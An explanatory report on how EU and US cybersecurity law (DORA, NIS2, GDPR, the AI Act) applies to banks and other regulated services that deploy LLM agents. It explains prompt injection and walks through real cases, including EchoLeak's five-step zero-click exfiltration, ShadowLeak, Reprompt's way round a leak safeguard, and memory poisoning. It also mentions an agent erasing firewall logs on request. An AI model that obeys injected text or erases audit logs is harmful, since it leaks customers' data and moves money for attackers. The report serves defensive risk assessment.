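# Cybersecurity duties when language models and agents are added to regulated services

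## What security duties does a regulated service already have?

A regulated service, such as a bank, an insurer or a hospital, is one whose operator owes security duties to a supervisor under a specific law. An operator usually falls under such a law because of its sector and size, not the software it runs. The European Union adopted its two main cybersecurity laws for operators in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and neither deals with language models. Regulated services are now adding language models to systems that those laws already cover, and often let the models send emails, change records or move money. The existing duties still apply, but they are harder to apply because the text a model reads can change what the model does.

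### Models, tools and agents

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from its input. On its own it can only write. Retrieval means fetching documents or records and placing them in the model's input, such as a customer's recent transactions alongside their question. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as one that queries a database, sends an email or makes a payment. An agent is a system in which an LLM chooses steps and carries them out through tools, without a person approving each one.

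In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance study for companies that build agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model. They also argue that an agent's legal position depends far more on the field it works in, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights that affects than on its internal design.

In an invented example, a mid-sized EU bank has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their account records, and can refund up to €200 at a time, 20 times a day, without approval. It can therefore pay out at most €4,000 a day. An outside supplier hosts the model, so customers' words and any records the assistant fetches to answer them leave the bank's own systems. The record lookup is retrieval, and the refund function is a tool. The whole system is an agent because nobody approves the individual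 refunds. It is a fairly ordinary one, since customer-service agents that process refunds come first in Nannini and colleagues' list of common deployments.

### The main laws

Seven laws come up repeatedly in this field.

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), obliges organisations that handle personal data to keep them secure.
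- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the European Union has applied since January 2025, sets technology-risk rules for twenty kinds of financial firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms.
- NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), sets cybersecurity duties for "essential" and "important" entities in many sectors, including health care.
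- The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a regulation of the European Union, sets security requirements for products with digital elements and places most of the duties on the manufacturer.
- The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with cybersecurity requirements for those in its high-risk class.
- The HIPAA Security Rule, a US federal rule, requires health care bodies and their contractors to protect electronic health information.
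- Part 500, New York State's cybersecurity regulation, requires the banks, insurers and other financial firms that the state licenses to run a cybersecurity programme.

These laws overlap less than the list suggests. Where a sector has its own EU law with requirements at least equivalent to those in NIS2, that law applies instead. DORA is that law for finance, so the bank follows DORA. The GDPR also applies, since emails and account records are personal data.

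For now, the security duties for the bank's assistant come mainly from DORA and the GDPR rather than the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues put a customer-service agent under the Act's transparency rules, and under its high-risk rules only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws in Annex I.

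The CRA applies less clearly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), interprets it as covering most AI agents, because it applies to standalone software with a network connection that a company places on the market. This clearly includes a ready-made agent sold by a vendor. It less clearly includes an assistant that a bank builds for its own use, since the CRA defines a manufacturer as someone who markets the product. According to the firm, the United Kingdom has its own GDPR, operational resilience rules for finance that resemble DORA, and network security regulations from 2018, with an update similar to NIS2 expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

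### Five duties that recur

Regulated services have much the same security duties across sectors. They must assess risks, take appropriate measures, oversee suppliers, report incidents, and keep management accountable. DORA has the fullest version of each duty.

Under DORA, a bank must identify all its sources of information and communication technology (ICT) risk, keep an inventory of its systems and the links between them, and reassess the risks at each major change. Connecting a model to the customer mailbox, the account database and the refund system almost certainly counts as a major change. The European Union also requires all but the smallest financial firms to monitor new technology continuously and work out how it affects their security needs, so a bank can't easily justify a missing assessment by saying the technology is new. The GDPR requires a separate impact assessment before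 processing starts if a new use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk.

The operator then has to act on what it found. The EU's NIS2 directive lists ten kinds of minimum measure, including incident handling, backups, access control and staff training. The DORA measure most relevant to agents limits access "to what is required for legitimate and approved functions and activities only". Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs and enforcing that limit outside the model. For the bank's assistant, this would mean at least that an email from one customer cannot get it to open another customer's records. DORA also requires the bank to record, test and approve every change to its ICT systems before the change goes live. That could be difficult if the supplier updates the hosted model on its own schedule.

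Under DORA, a bank that buys an ICT service from a supplier must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for its own compliance. DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services supplied through ICT systems on an ongoing basis, which seems broad enough to include a hosted language model. Before signing a contract, the bank must check that the supplier is suitable and, for important services, consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. The contract must state where the supplier will process the data and oblige the supplier to help in an incident, either free or at a price fixed beforehand.

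Stricter terms apply where the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would materially damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The bank and its supervisor then need unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. An assistant that handles most of the bank's payment disputes probably supports such a function, but one that answers a small share of routine emails may well not.

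The European Union requires banks to record every incident but report only "major" ones, meaning those with a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions. Under NIS2, the threshold for reporting is severe disruption or financial loss for the operator, or considerable damage to other people. Under the GDPR, an organisation must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A bank might therefore have to report a leak of a few customers' records to the data protection authority but not to the financial supervisor. Reporting deadlines are short, often hours or days.

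The last duty falls on senior management. DORA gives a bank's management body "ultimate responsibility" for ICT risk. Its members must approve the policy on suppliers, set the level of risk the bank will tolerate, and maintain enough knowledge to understand what they are approving. NIS2 goes further by requiring member states to make management bodies liable for infringements. The GDPR requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate its compliance, but this general duty does not single out directors. At the bank, a product team may well have picked the €200 limit, but the board sets the risk tolerance that the limit must fit within.

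### How much security the laws demand

None of these duties depends on the kind of software involved. NIS2 defines a network and information system to include any device that automatically processes digital data under a program, and DORA uses the same definition, so both laws covered the assistant from its first day. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act likewise does not define an agent. They take this to be deliberate, since a functional definition of "AI system" does not need rewriting each time designs change. The Digital Omnibus has since added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

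Technology-neutral law leaves operators to work out for themselves what its general wording requires of a particular system. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, had published no guidance specifically about agents.

The laws also don't require perfect security. The EU's NIS2 defines security as the ability to resist harmful events "at a given level of confidence". Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, their size and exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk". The CRA's essential requirements, which Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces, start by requiring "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks".

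Read as a whole, DORA makes a successful attack a reason for the supervisor to ask questions, not proof by itself that the bank broke the law. One passage looks stricter because it requires a bank's ICT solutions to "prevent" breaches of confidentiality and the loss of data, without qualification. But the same paragraph requires solutions that are appropriate under DORA's proportionality principle, and the preceding point requires them only to minimise the risk of unauthorised access. When a weakness has no complete fix, compliance therefore depends largely on what counts as appropriate.

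### Who holds which role

The bank and its model supplier have different titles under different laws. In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank is the controller for its customers' emails. The model supplier is normally a processor, and European Union law requires it to have a written contract with the controller and follow the controller's documented instructions. A processor that starts using the data for purposes it has chosen itself becomes a controller for that use. A supplier that trained its own future models on the bank's emails, without instructions to do so, would risk becoming a controller for that training.

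The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If the bank built the assistant around the hosted model, it is both provider and deployer, and the model supplier is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the bank bought the assistant ready-made, it is only a deployer.

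"Provider" means different things in DORA and the AI Act. DORA's "ICT third-party service provider" is the outside supplier, while the AI Act's "provider" may be the bank itself. "Model supplier" is a less ambiguous term for the company that develops or hosts the model.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and plain error

Discussions of AI security often conflate three different kinds of event. The first is an attack on the bank's AI, such as an email with hidden text telling the assistant to issue a refund. This type of attack is called prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The second is an attack carried out with AI, such as a criminal using a language model to write convincing fake emails to the bank's staff, which would work just as well against a bank that had no AI. The third is an error that involves no attacker, such as the assistant misreading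 an honest complaint and putting another customer's balance in its reply.

The draft Cyber AI Profile from NIST, the US standards institute, gives guidelines on AI and cybersecurity in three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The draft's examples of systems to secure include AI that handles customers' first contact with a company, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. None of the three focus areas is specifically about errors that occur without an attacker. The profile may still change, because NIST issued it as a preliminary draft and took comments until 30 January 2026.

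An operator can have duties under European law after a security incident even if there was no attacker. DORA defines a cyber-attack as a malicious incident, but its definition of an "ICT-related incident" includes any unplanned event that compromises the security of systems and harms data or services. The GDPR covers "accidental or unlawful" disclosure, so the misdirected balance can be a personal data breach even though the assistant made a mistake. A refund paid in error is less clear, because it may not have compromised security.

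A single event can also fall into more than one category, as when a criminal uses one model to write the hidden text that manipulates another. The categories can be hard to tell apart afterwards. In the bank's payment log, a €200 refund that an attacker induced looks the same as one that the assistant got wrong, so the bank can identify the cause only if it has kept the email.

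## How does adding a model or an agent change what can be attacked?

Before the bank in the example had an assistant, someone who wanted a refund they weren't owed had to deceive a member of staff, take over a staff login or find a flaw in the bank's software. Those routes still exist, but the assistant lets an attacker also try writing text that the model will read. This takes no login and little technical skill, and the text can arrive through channels the bank had little reason to guard, such as the reference line on a payment.

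### How prompt injection works

When a customer emails the assistant, the bank's software combines the email with the bank's own instructions (how to address customers, when a refund is due), the account records, and the results of any earlier tool calls into one long input. The model then predicts the text that comes next. Often that text is a reply to the customer, but sometimes it is a structured request to call the refund tool, naming an account and an amount, and the bank's software then makes the payment. An attacker who can change what the model predicts can therefore trigger a refund without access to the refund system.

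*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a language model's input as a single stream of tokens. Developers divide it with role tags, which label each passage as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. The tags are supposed to stop a web page or an email from overriding the operator, but they only influence the model's predictions, and nothing forces the model to follow them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

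Prompt injection is direct when the attacker writes malicious instructions to the assistant, and indirect when the attacker plants them in something the assistant will later read while working for someone else. *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on how agents manage memory, gives three reasons why the indirect form can do more harm. An innocent user can trigger it by asking the agent to fetch a document that contains the instructions, agents often have powerful tools, and an attacker can plant the same instructions in many places and reach many agents at once.

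Indirect injection also gets around access checks. When a customer asks about their own account, the bank's checks pass because the customer is entitled to see it, and the attacker's text comes in with the records. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a similar problem with the connectors that link agents to outside services, where injected text can steer the agent without violating surface-level access controls.

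### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Security engineers solved a problem that looks much like this one, called SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. The attacker types SQL commands into a form that expects something harmless, such as a surname. A carelessly written program pastes the input into its own command, and the database runs the whole thing. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the program send the database a command with a blank in it and supply the surname separately. The database then treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as a command.

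A language model's input has no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a designer can enforce the difference. A model only predicts the next token. Training it to prefer its operator's instructions, or marking which parts of the input are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

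David C, a technical director at the centre, proposes treating the model as a confused deputy instead. A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Engineers can normally fix this, for example by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C argues that a model is "inherently confusable" because it can't reliably tell whose request a piece of text represents. Operators should therefore plan for residual risk, the risk that remains after all their security measures are in place. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

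The NCSC post says that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. A later paper, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless the architecture enforces a separation. Current models are of this kind. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests a design that feeds the operator's text and the user's text to the model in separate streams. In two fairly small models, this lowered the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) on nearly every test, but it did not rule out successful attacks. The weakness may therefore belong to today's designs rather than to all language models, though that is little help to a bank buying a model now.

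Even complete separation would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools, even if the agent never follows an outside instruction. For example, if a bank asks an agent to pay an invoice that lists a fraudster's account number, the agent can do exactly what the bank asked and still send the money to the fraudster, as a human clerk might.

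The history of SQL injection suggests how long adjustment can take. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after engineers first described the flaw, and breaches continued until safer defaults spread. Victims included Sony Pictures and LinkedIn, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. David C fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications, this time with no equivalent of the parameterised query to end it.

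### The assistant, part by part

Attackers could always use customer emails against a bank by fooling a person or sending malicious software. Now the wording of an email can also affect a system that opens records and pays refunds, and an attacker can try many versions with little effort. The attacker may not even need to trick the system. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions circulating on Telegram showed how to get Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. They had asked the assistant to replace the owner's email address with their own, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, and Meta has since fixed the flaw. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about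 AI security, thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the real mistake was letting a support bot complete an account recovery on request. That seems right, because a filter looking for hidden instructions would probably have let such an ordinary request through.

An assistant can turn the records it retrieves into a route for attack. Previously, text in a payment reference could at worst mislead whoever read it on a statement. Blue41, a security firm, tested the assistant of a large European bank by sending a customer account €0.02 with crafted text in the description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description and then displayed, inside the bank's own app, a fake request to log in again. The bank's filters missed the text because it looked too much like ordinary transaction data. This was a controlled demonstration, the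 bank has since fixed the problem, and Blue41 sells monitoring for such systems. Still, the firm's list of fields that outsiders can write to is useful to any operator: payment references, merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and notes in customer files. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a business bank whose assistant made an old kind of web flaw reachable through payment references, a route the firm considers highly unlikely in an ordinary web interface.

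Memory is mostly a new target. If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, text it reads today can influence what it does weeks later in a conversation about something else. A clerk's notes could also mislead a colleague, but the colleague would read them before acting. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and describes one attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries alone, with a 98.2% success rate. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions, so a bank whose assistant passes a standard security test has learned little about the security of the assistant's memory.

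Before the bank added a model, only staff screens and fixed programs could call its refund function. Now a model chooses when to call it, based on the text in its input. Attacks can also come through the tools, because the model chooses a tool partly by its description, and whatever the tool returns goes back into the model's input. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Chu describes a legitimate-looking connector whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions that make the agent leak data. A bank that connects an outside company's calendar or document service therefore also lets that company put text into its model's input.

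The agent logs in to other systems with credentials, which are keys or tokens. A stolen staff login gives an attacker only what one clerk can see, but the agent serves every customer, so its credentials may well open every account. A thief who has them can bypass the model entirely. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, a support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the outdated permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

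Malicious updates to suppliers' software were already a danger to banks, but a bank is less likely to spot one in a hosted model because it can't inspect the model's internals. Traficom's *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Finnish transport and communications agency, notes that poisoned training data can create a backdoor that stays invisible until a particular trigger activates it. A legitimate update may also change how the model reacts to injected text, in which case the bank's earlier security test results no longer apply to the system it is running.

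The bank would look in its logs for evidence of all this. Ordinary logs record who opened which record and when, which is of limited use to a thief. David C recommends considering logs of the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. The bank needs that detail to tell a refund induced by an attacker from a mistaken one. But the logs then contain customers' emails and account records, so they could be nearly as useful to a thief as the database. An agent that can write to its own logs can also destroy the evidence. The agencies give the example of an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to.

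### Why each tool multiplies the harm

To judge the worst case, David C imagines giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The harm would depend on which tools the agent has and how they combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to compare designs. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the operator should have another reliable way to check them.

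The table applies this to three versions of the bank's assistant, all of which read emails from strangers and send replies.

| Version | What it can reach | Worst case if an injection succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers general questions | Public product information | False answers in the bank's name |
| Also reads records | Customers' account data | Disclosure of any record the lookup tool can open |
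| Also pays refunds | Account data and money | The same disclosure, plus up to €4,000 a day |

If an attacker's email manipulates the version of the assistant that only answers, the attacker mostly gets a strange reply. Other people are affected only if the attacker can plant text in the material the assistant consults when it answers them.

Adding the record lookup means the assistant can send one customer's records to another, which neither the lookup tool nor the reply function could do alone. On a strict reading of Meta's rule, this version already has all three properties, because an email reply is external communication. The bank can prevent such leaks with ordinary code that lets the assistant open only the sender's account and reply only to the address on file. Even then, text in a payment reference could make the assistant mislead the account's real owner, as in Blue41's test.

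The refund tool gives an attacker a way to steal money. An attacker who can also see past purchases can claim refunds that match them, which are much harder to spot in the payment log. If nobody noticed, refunds at the full limit would add up to €120,000 over a 30-day month. If the payment system enforces the limit, it holds whatever the model does, but a prompt injection could override a limit written only in the model's instructions.

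Chu describes this kind of harm as arising from a combination of authorised actions, each of which may look acceptable on its own. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of tools. Going from three tools to six raises the number of pairs from three to fifteen. Someone at the bank has to check these pairs, even though most are harmless.

Banks are already building assistants that can make payments. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a digital banking assistant with one agent for common questions and another for payments. Early reports describe attacks on agents that can pay, though these concern agents browsing the web rather than a bank's own assistant. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports that the security firm Zscaler documented two campaigns that used hidden text on websites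 to attack such agents. The entry is a machine-written summary, so it is weak evidence of how common or costly these attacks are.

### What six cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026 the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, together with two from the United States, published the joint guidance on agents. It was the first from these five countries on the subject, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

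- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as unvetted components or permissions that the system checks only once.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected ways, whether by themselves or because an attacker manipulates them.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside services, through which one failure can spread.
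- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why the system acted as it did.

Prompt injection appears explicitly under behaviour, but the damage it does also depends on the other four categories. In the agencies' main example, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and deal with vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, because the logs show what looks like normal activity by a trusted agent. The agencies call this a confused deputy. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but the organisation's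 shortcuts are fairly ordinary.

Their most restrictive advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they don't define either term. Taken literally, this would rule out many uses in regulated services. Account records are sensitive, so the bank couldn't use either the version of its assistant that reads records or the one that pays refunds. A hospital couldn't let an agent read patient files to arrange appointments, and an insurer couldn't let one settle even small claims. An agent could answer general questions about opening hours or products, but it might not be allowed to sort incoming mail, because customers may include sensitive details. Current practice is very different, and agents that process refunds are already common.

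Other parts of the guidance fit poorly with such a strict reading. The agencies recommend human approval before high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, which would be pointless if agents never did anything important. They also recommend deploying agents in stages, starting with low-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones can follow. A more workable interpretation is that the limit applies to what an agent does without supervision. The bank could then let the assistant prepare refunds and have staff approve each one, though this would save much less time than the bank had hoped.

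The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Mayer Brown expects that it may influence what regulators ask for (*Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). A bank that keeps its assistant should therefore be ready to explain why the task counts as low-risk and non-sensitive. The refunds may be easier to defend because the bank can cap the loss, but access to every customer's account records is hard to describe as non-sensitive.

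## How do these systems leak data, and what have real incidents shown?

Customers' records can leave the bank through its assistant in at least six ways, and only one of them depends on prompt injection. Most of the others are familiar security problems that an assistant makes more likely or more damaging, such as a permission check that fails or a supplier that keeps copies. Each needs its own control, because a filter that catches malicious emails, for example, will not stop a thief who has stolen the assistant's login.

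| Route | What could happen at the bank | Main control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | An email makes the assistant send account records to an outsider | Close every way out that the task doesn't need | Research attacks on deployed products; anonymous survey reports |
| Retrieval that ignores access rights | The assistant fetches a record that the person asking may not see | Check permissions before anything reaches the model | A real fault in a deployed product, with no known outside disclosure |
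| Stolen connector credentials | A thief uses the assistant's key to open the account database | Narrow, short-lived keys that the bank can quickly revoke | Real thefts |
| Prompts and logs kept by a supplier | An intruder reads customers' emails on the supplier's servers | Send less data, and test what the supplier does with it | Real breaches |
| Memorised training data | The model repeats a customer's details that it learned in training | Keep customer records out of training | Mostly research; anonymous survey reports |
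| Staff using unapproved tools | A clerk pastes a complaint file into a public chatbot | Offer an approved tool and look for unapproved ones | Real incidents |

### Injected instructions and EchoLeak

The best-known leak through prompt injection is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read an employee's emails and any files the employee could open, so it combined strangers' text with private data much as the bank's assistant does. Researchers at the company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June, under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

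1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot but reads like an ordinary request to a person, so Microsoft's injection filter misses it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and all of it goes into the model's input.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links, but it missed this way of formatting them.
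4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it automatically. The program blocks unknown sites, but this request goes through a Microsoft service that it trusts.
5. The attacker finds the confidential details in the log of their own web server.

The employee didn't have to click anything and would have noticed at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint of the cause. Copilot had no tool for sending emails, but the data got out because a program displayed the model's answer. So even a version of the bank's assistant that only shows text in the banking app could leak records if the app loads images from addresses the model wrote.

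Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores reflect how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much data it could expose. They don't measure actual harm, and there seems to have been none. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it, so customers had nothing to install. The company said that nobody had exploited it in the wild (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) and that attackers had not reached sensitive user data (Windows Central, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*).

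Outsiders mostly have to rely on Microsoft's account of this, since the attack was hidden from the people it would have affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of using prompt injection to take data from a production system, though the only people known to have taken data this way were the researchers who reported it.

The method wasn't new. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Researchers have since found the same combination elsewhere:

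- ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the agent's own servers, so monitoring on the victim's computer or company network could miss it entirely.
- A flaw in Google's Gemini assistant let an attacker hide instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could often see, according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026).
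- Reprompt used a link to Microsoft's consumer Copilot that contained instructions. A safeguard against leaks checked only the first request, so the researchers had Copilot do everything twice. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) notes that business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

The vendors have fixed all three. The Gemini case is the hardest to defend against because the data left through a tool the assistant was supposed to use. The bank's assistant has to reply to customers, so the bank can restrict where the replies go but can't turn them off.

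Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outsiders' emails away from internal documents in the model's input, and they report that Microsoft has added similar options. This makes Copilot somewhat less useful, but an employee can still ask about internal files. The bank's assistant would lose much more of its usefulness, because its purpose is to read outsiders' emails and look up their records.

### Retrieval that ignores access rights

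An assistant can also retrieve the wrong material without any attacker. A bug led Copilot to summarise emails that companies had labelled confidential, although the labels and data loss prevention policies (rules that restrict how software handles sensitive material) should have prevented this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the bug to 21 January 2026 and reports that Microsoft has deployed a fix. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes it to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

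Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the emails were in the users' own folders. The failure was that Copilot processed text that the companies had labelled off-limits to it. A company may apply such labels because it doesn't want certain documents going into a language model, whoever is asking.

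A similar bug could do more damage at the bank, because its assistant serves every customer and could send one customer's records to another. The retrieval system should therefore check who is asking and withhold other customers' records from the model. The Copilot bug also suggests that the bank should repeat its tests after each update, because the labels failed even though the affected companies had set them up.

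### Stolen credentials and Salesloft Drift

Salesloft runs Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept information about their own customers. Each connection used an OAuth token, a key that lets one application into another without a password. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from the companies' Salesforce systems.

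Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the number that lost data could be lower. Wiz reports that the thieves also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes that customers had linked to Drift. Some affected companies believed the thieves wanted contact and support details for later attacks.

This was a credential failure. The attackers did not need Drift's model, and the same tokens would have given them access to the same databases if Drift had been a simple contact form. Defences against prompt injection would therefore not have helped. Google found no flaw in Salesforce, which had accepted valid tokens. Revoking the tokens stopped the theft, and the companies then had to replace every credential connected to Drift.

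Customers learned slowly what had happened. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but according to Krebs on Security (2025), the company didn't say anyone had stolen tokens. Google warned the public on 26 August, 18 days after the copying began. A bank that relies on a vendor like this can limit the damage in advance by using short-lived tokens that open only the records the assistant needs, and by setting an alert for unusually large downloads.

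### Prompts and logs at the supplier

Because an outside supplier hosts the model, customers' records can leak from the supplier even when the assistant works perfectly. HD Moore, head of research at the security company Dragos, tested how often similar leaks happen by placing "canary tokens" in two million prompts, the inputs that customers send to a model (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). The tokens were fake login details and unique web addresses. Each appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use one meant that someone or something had read that prompt.

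Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports on a test that ran from July to November 2026 and found evidence of break-ins at three or more companies that host models. In the worst case, thieves stole a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The same hosts were processing real customers' prompts, which the thieves almost certainly copied too. On one marketplace, resellers could read and keep prompts through standard logging, without any break-in.

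Many of these prompts travel through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which lets a developer reach hundreds of models through one connection and passes each request to a company that hosts the model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it responded by removing three hosts, withdrawing its "zero data retention" status from 125 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host), some as a precaution, and telling all the customers who might be affected. OpenRouter said the research had not shown any breach of its own systems. As of 1 December it had not named the three hosts, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

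ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises three hosts' published explanations of their own incidents. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a login on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests. A routing error at Novita sent some requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November.

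A promise not to store prompts would have helped only with the samples at Together AI. It doesn't stop an intruder from reading requests while a server processes them, which may also have happened in November at NEAR AI. That company offers a "confidential" mode that shields data from the people who operate the server. According to its report to customers, covered in The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker exploited a flaw in the software running inside the protected area and could have seen confidential requests. The promise also wouldn't have kept Novita's requests on the right servers. Even a contract that names the place of processing, as DORA requires, can't reveal a routing mistake.

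MiniMax disputes part of what Moore found. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that one secret link appeared weeks later in a workplace chat channel, and that devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. MiniMax said its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations and had found no evidence that outsiders saw them. Such scanning could explain automated visits to the link, but it less clearly explains why the link appeared in a chat channel.

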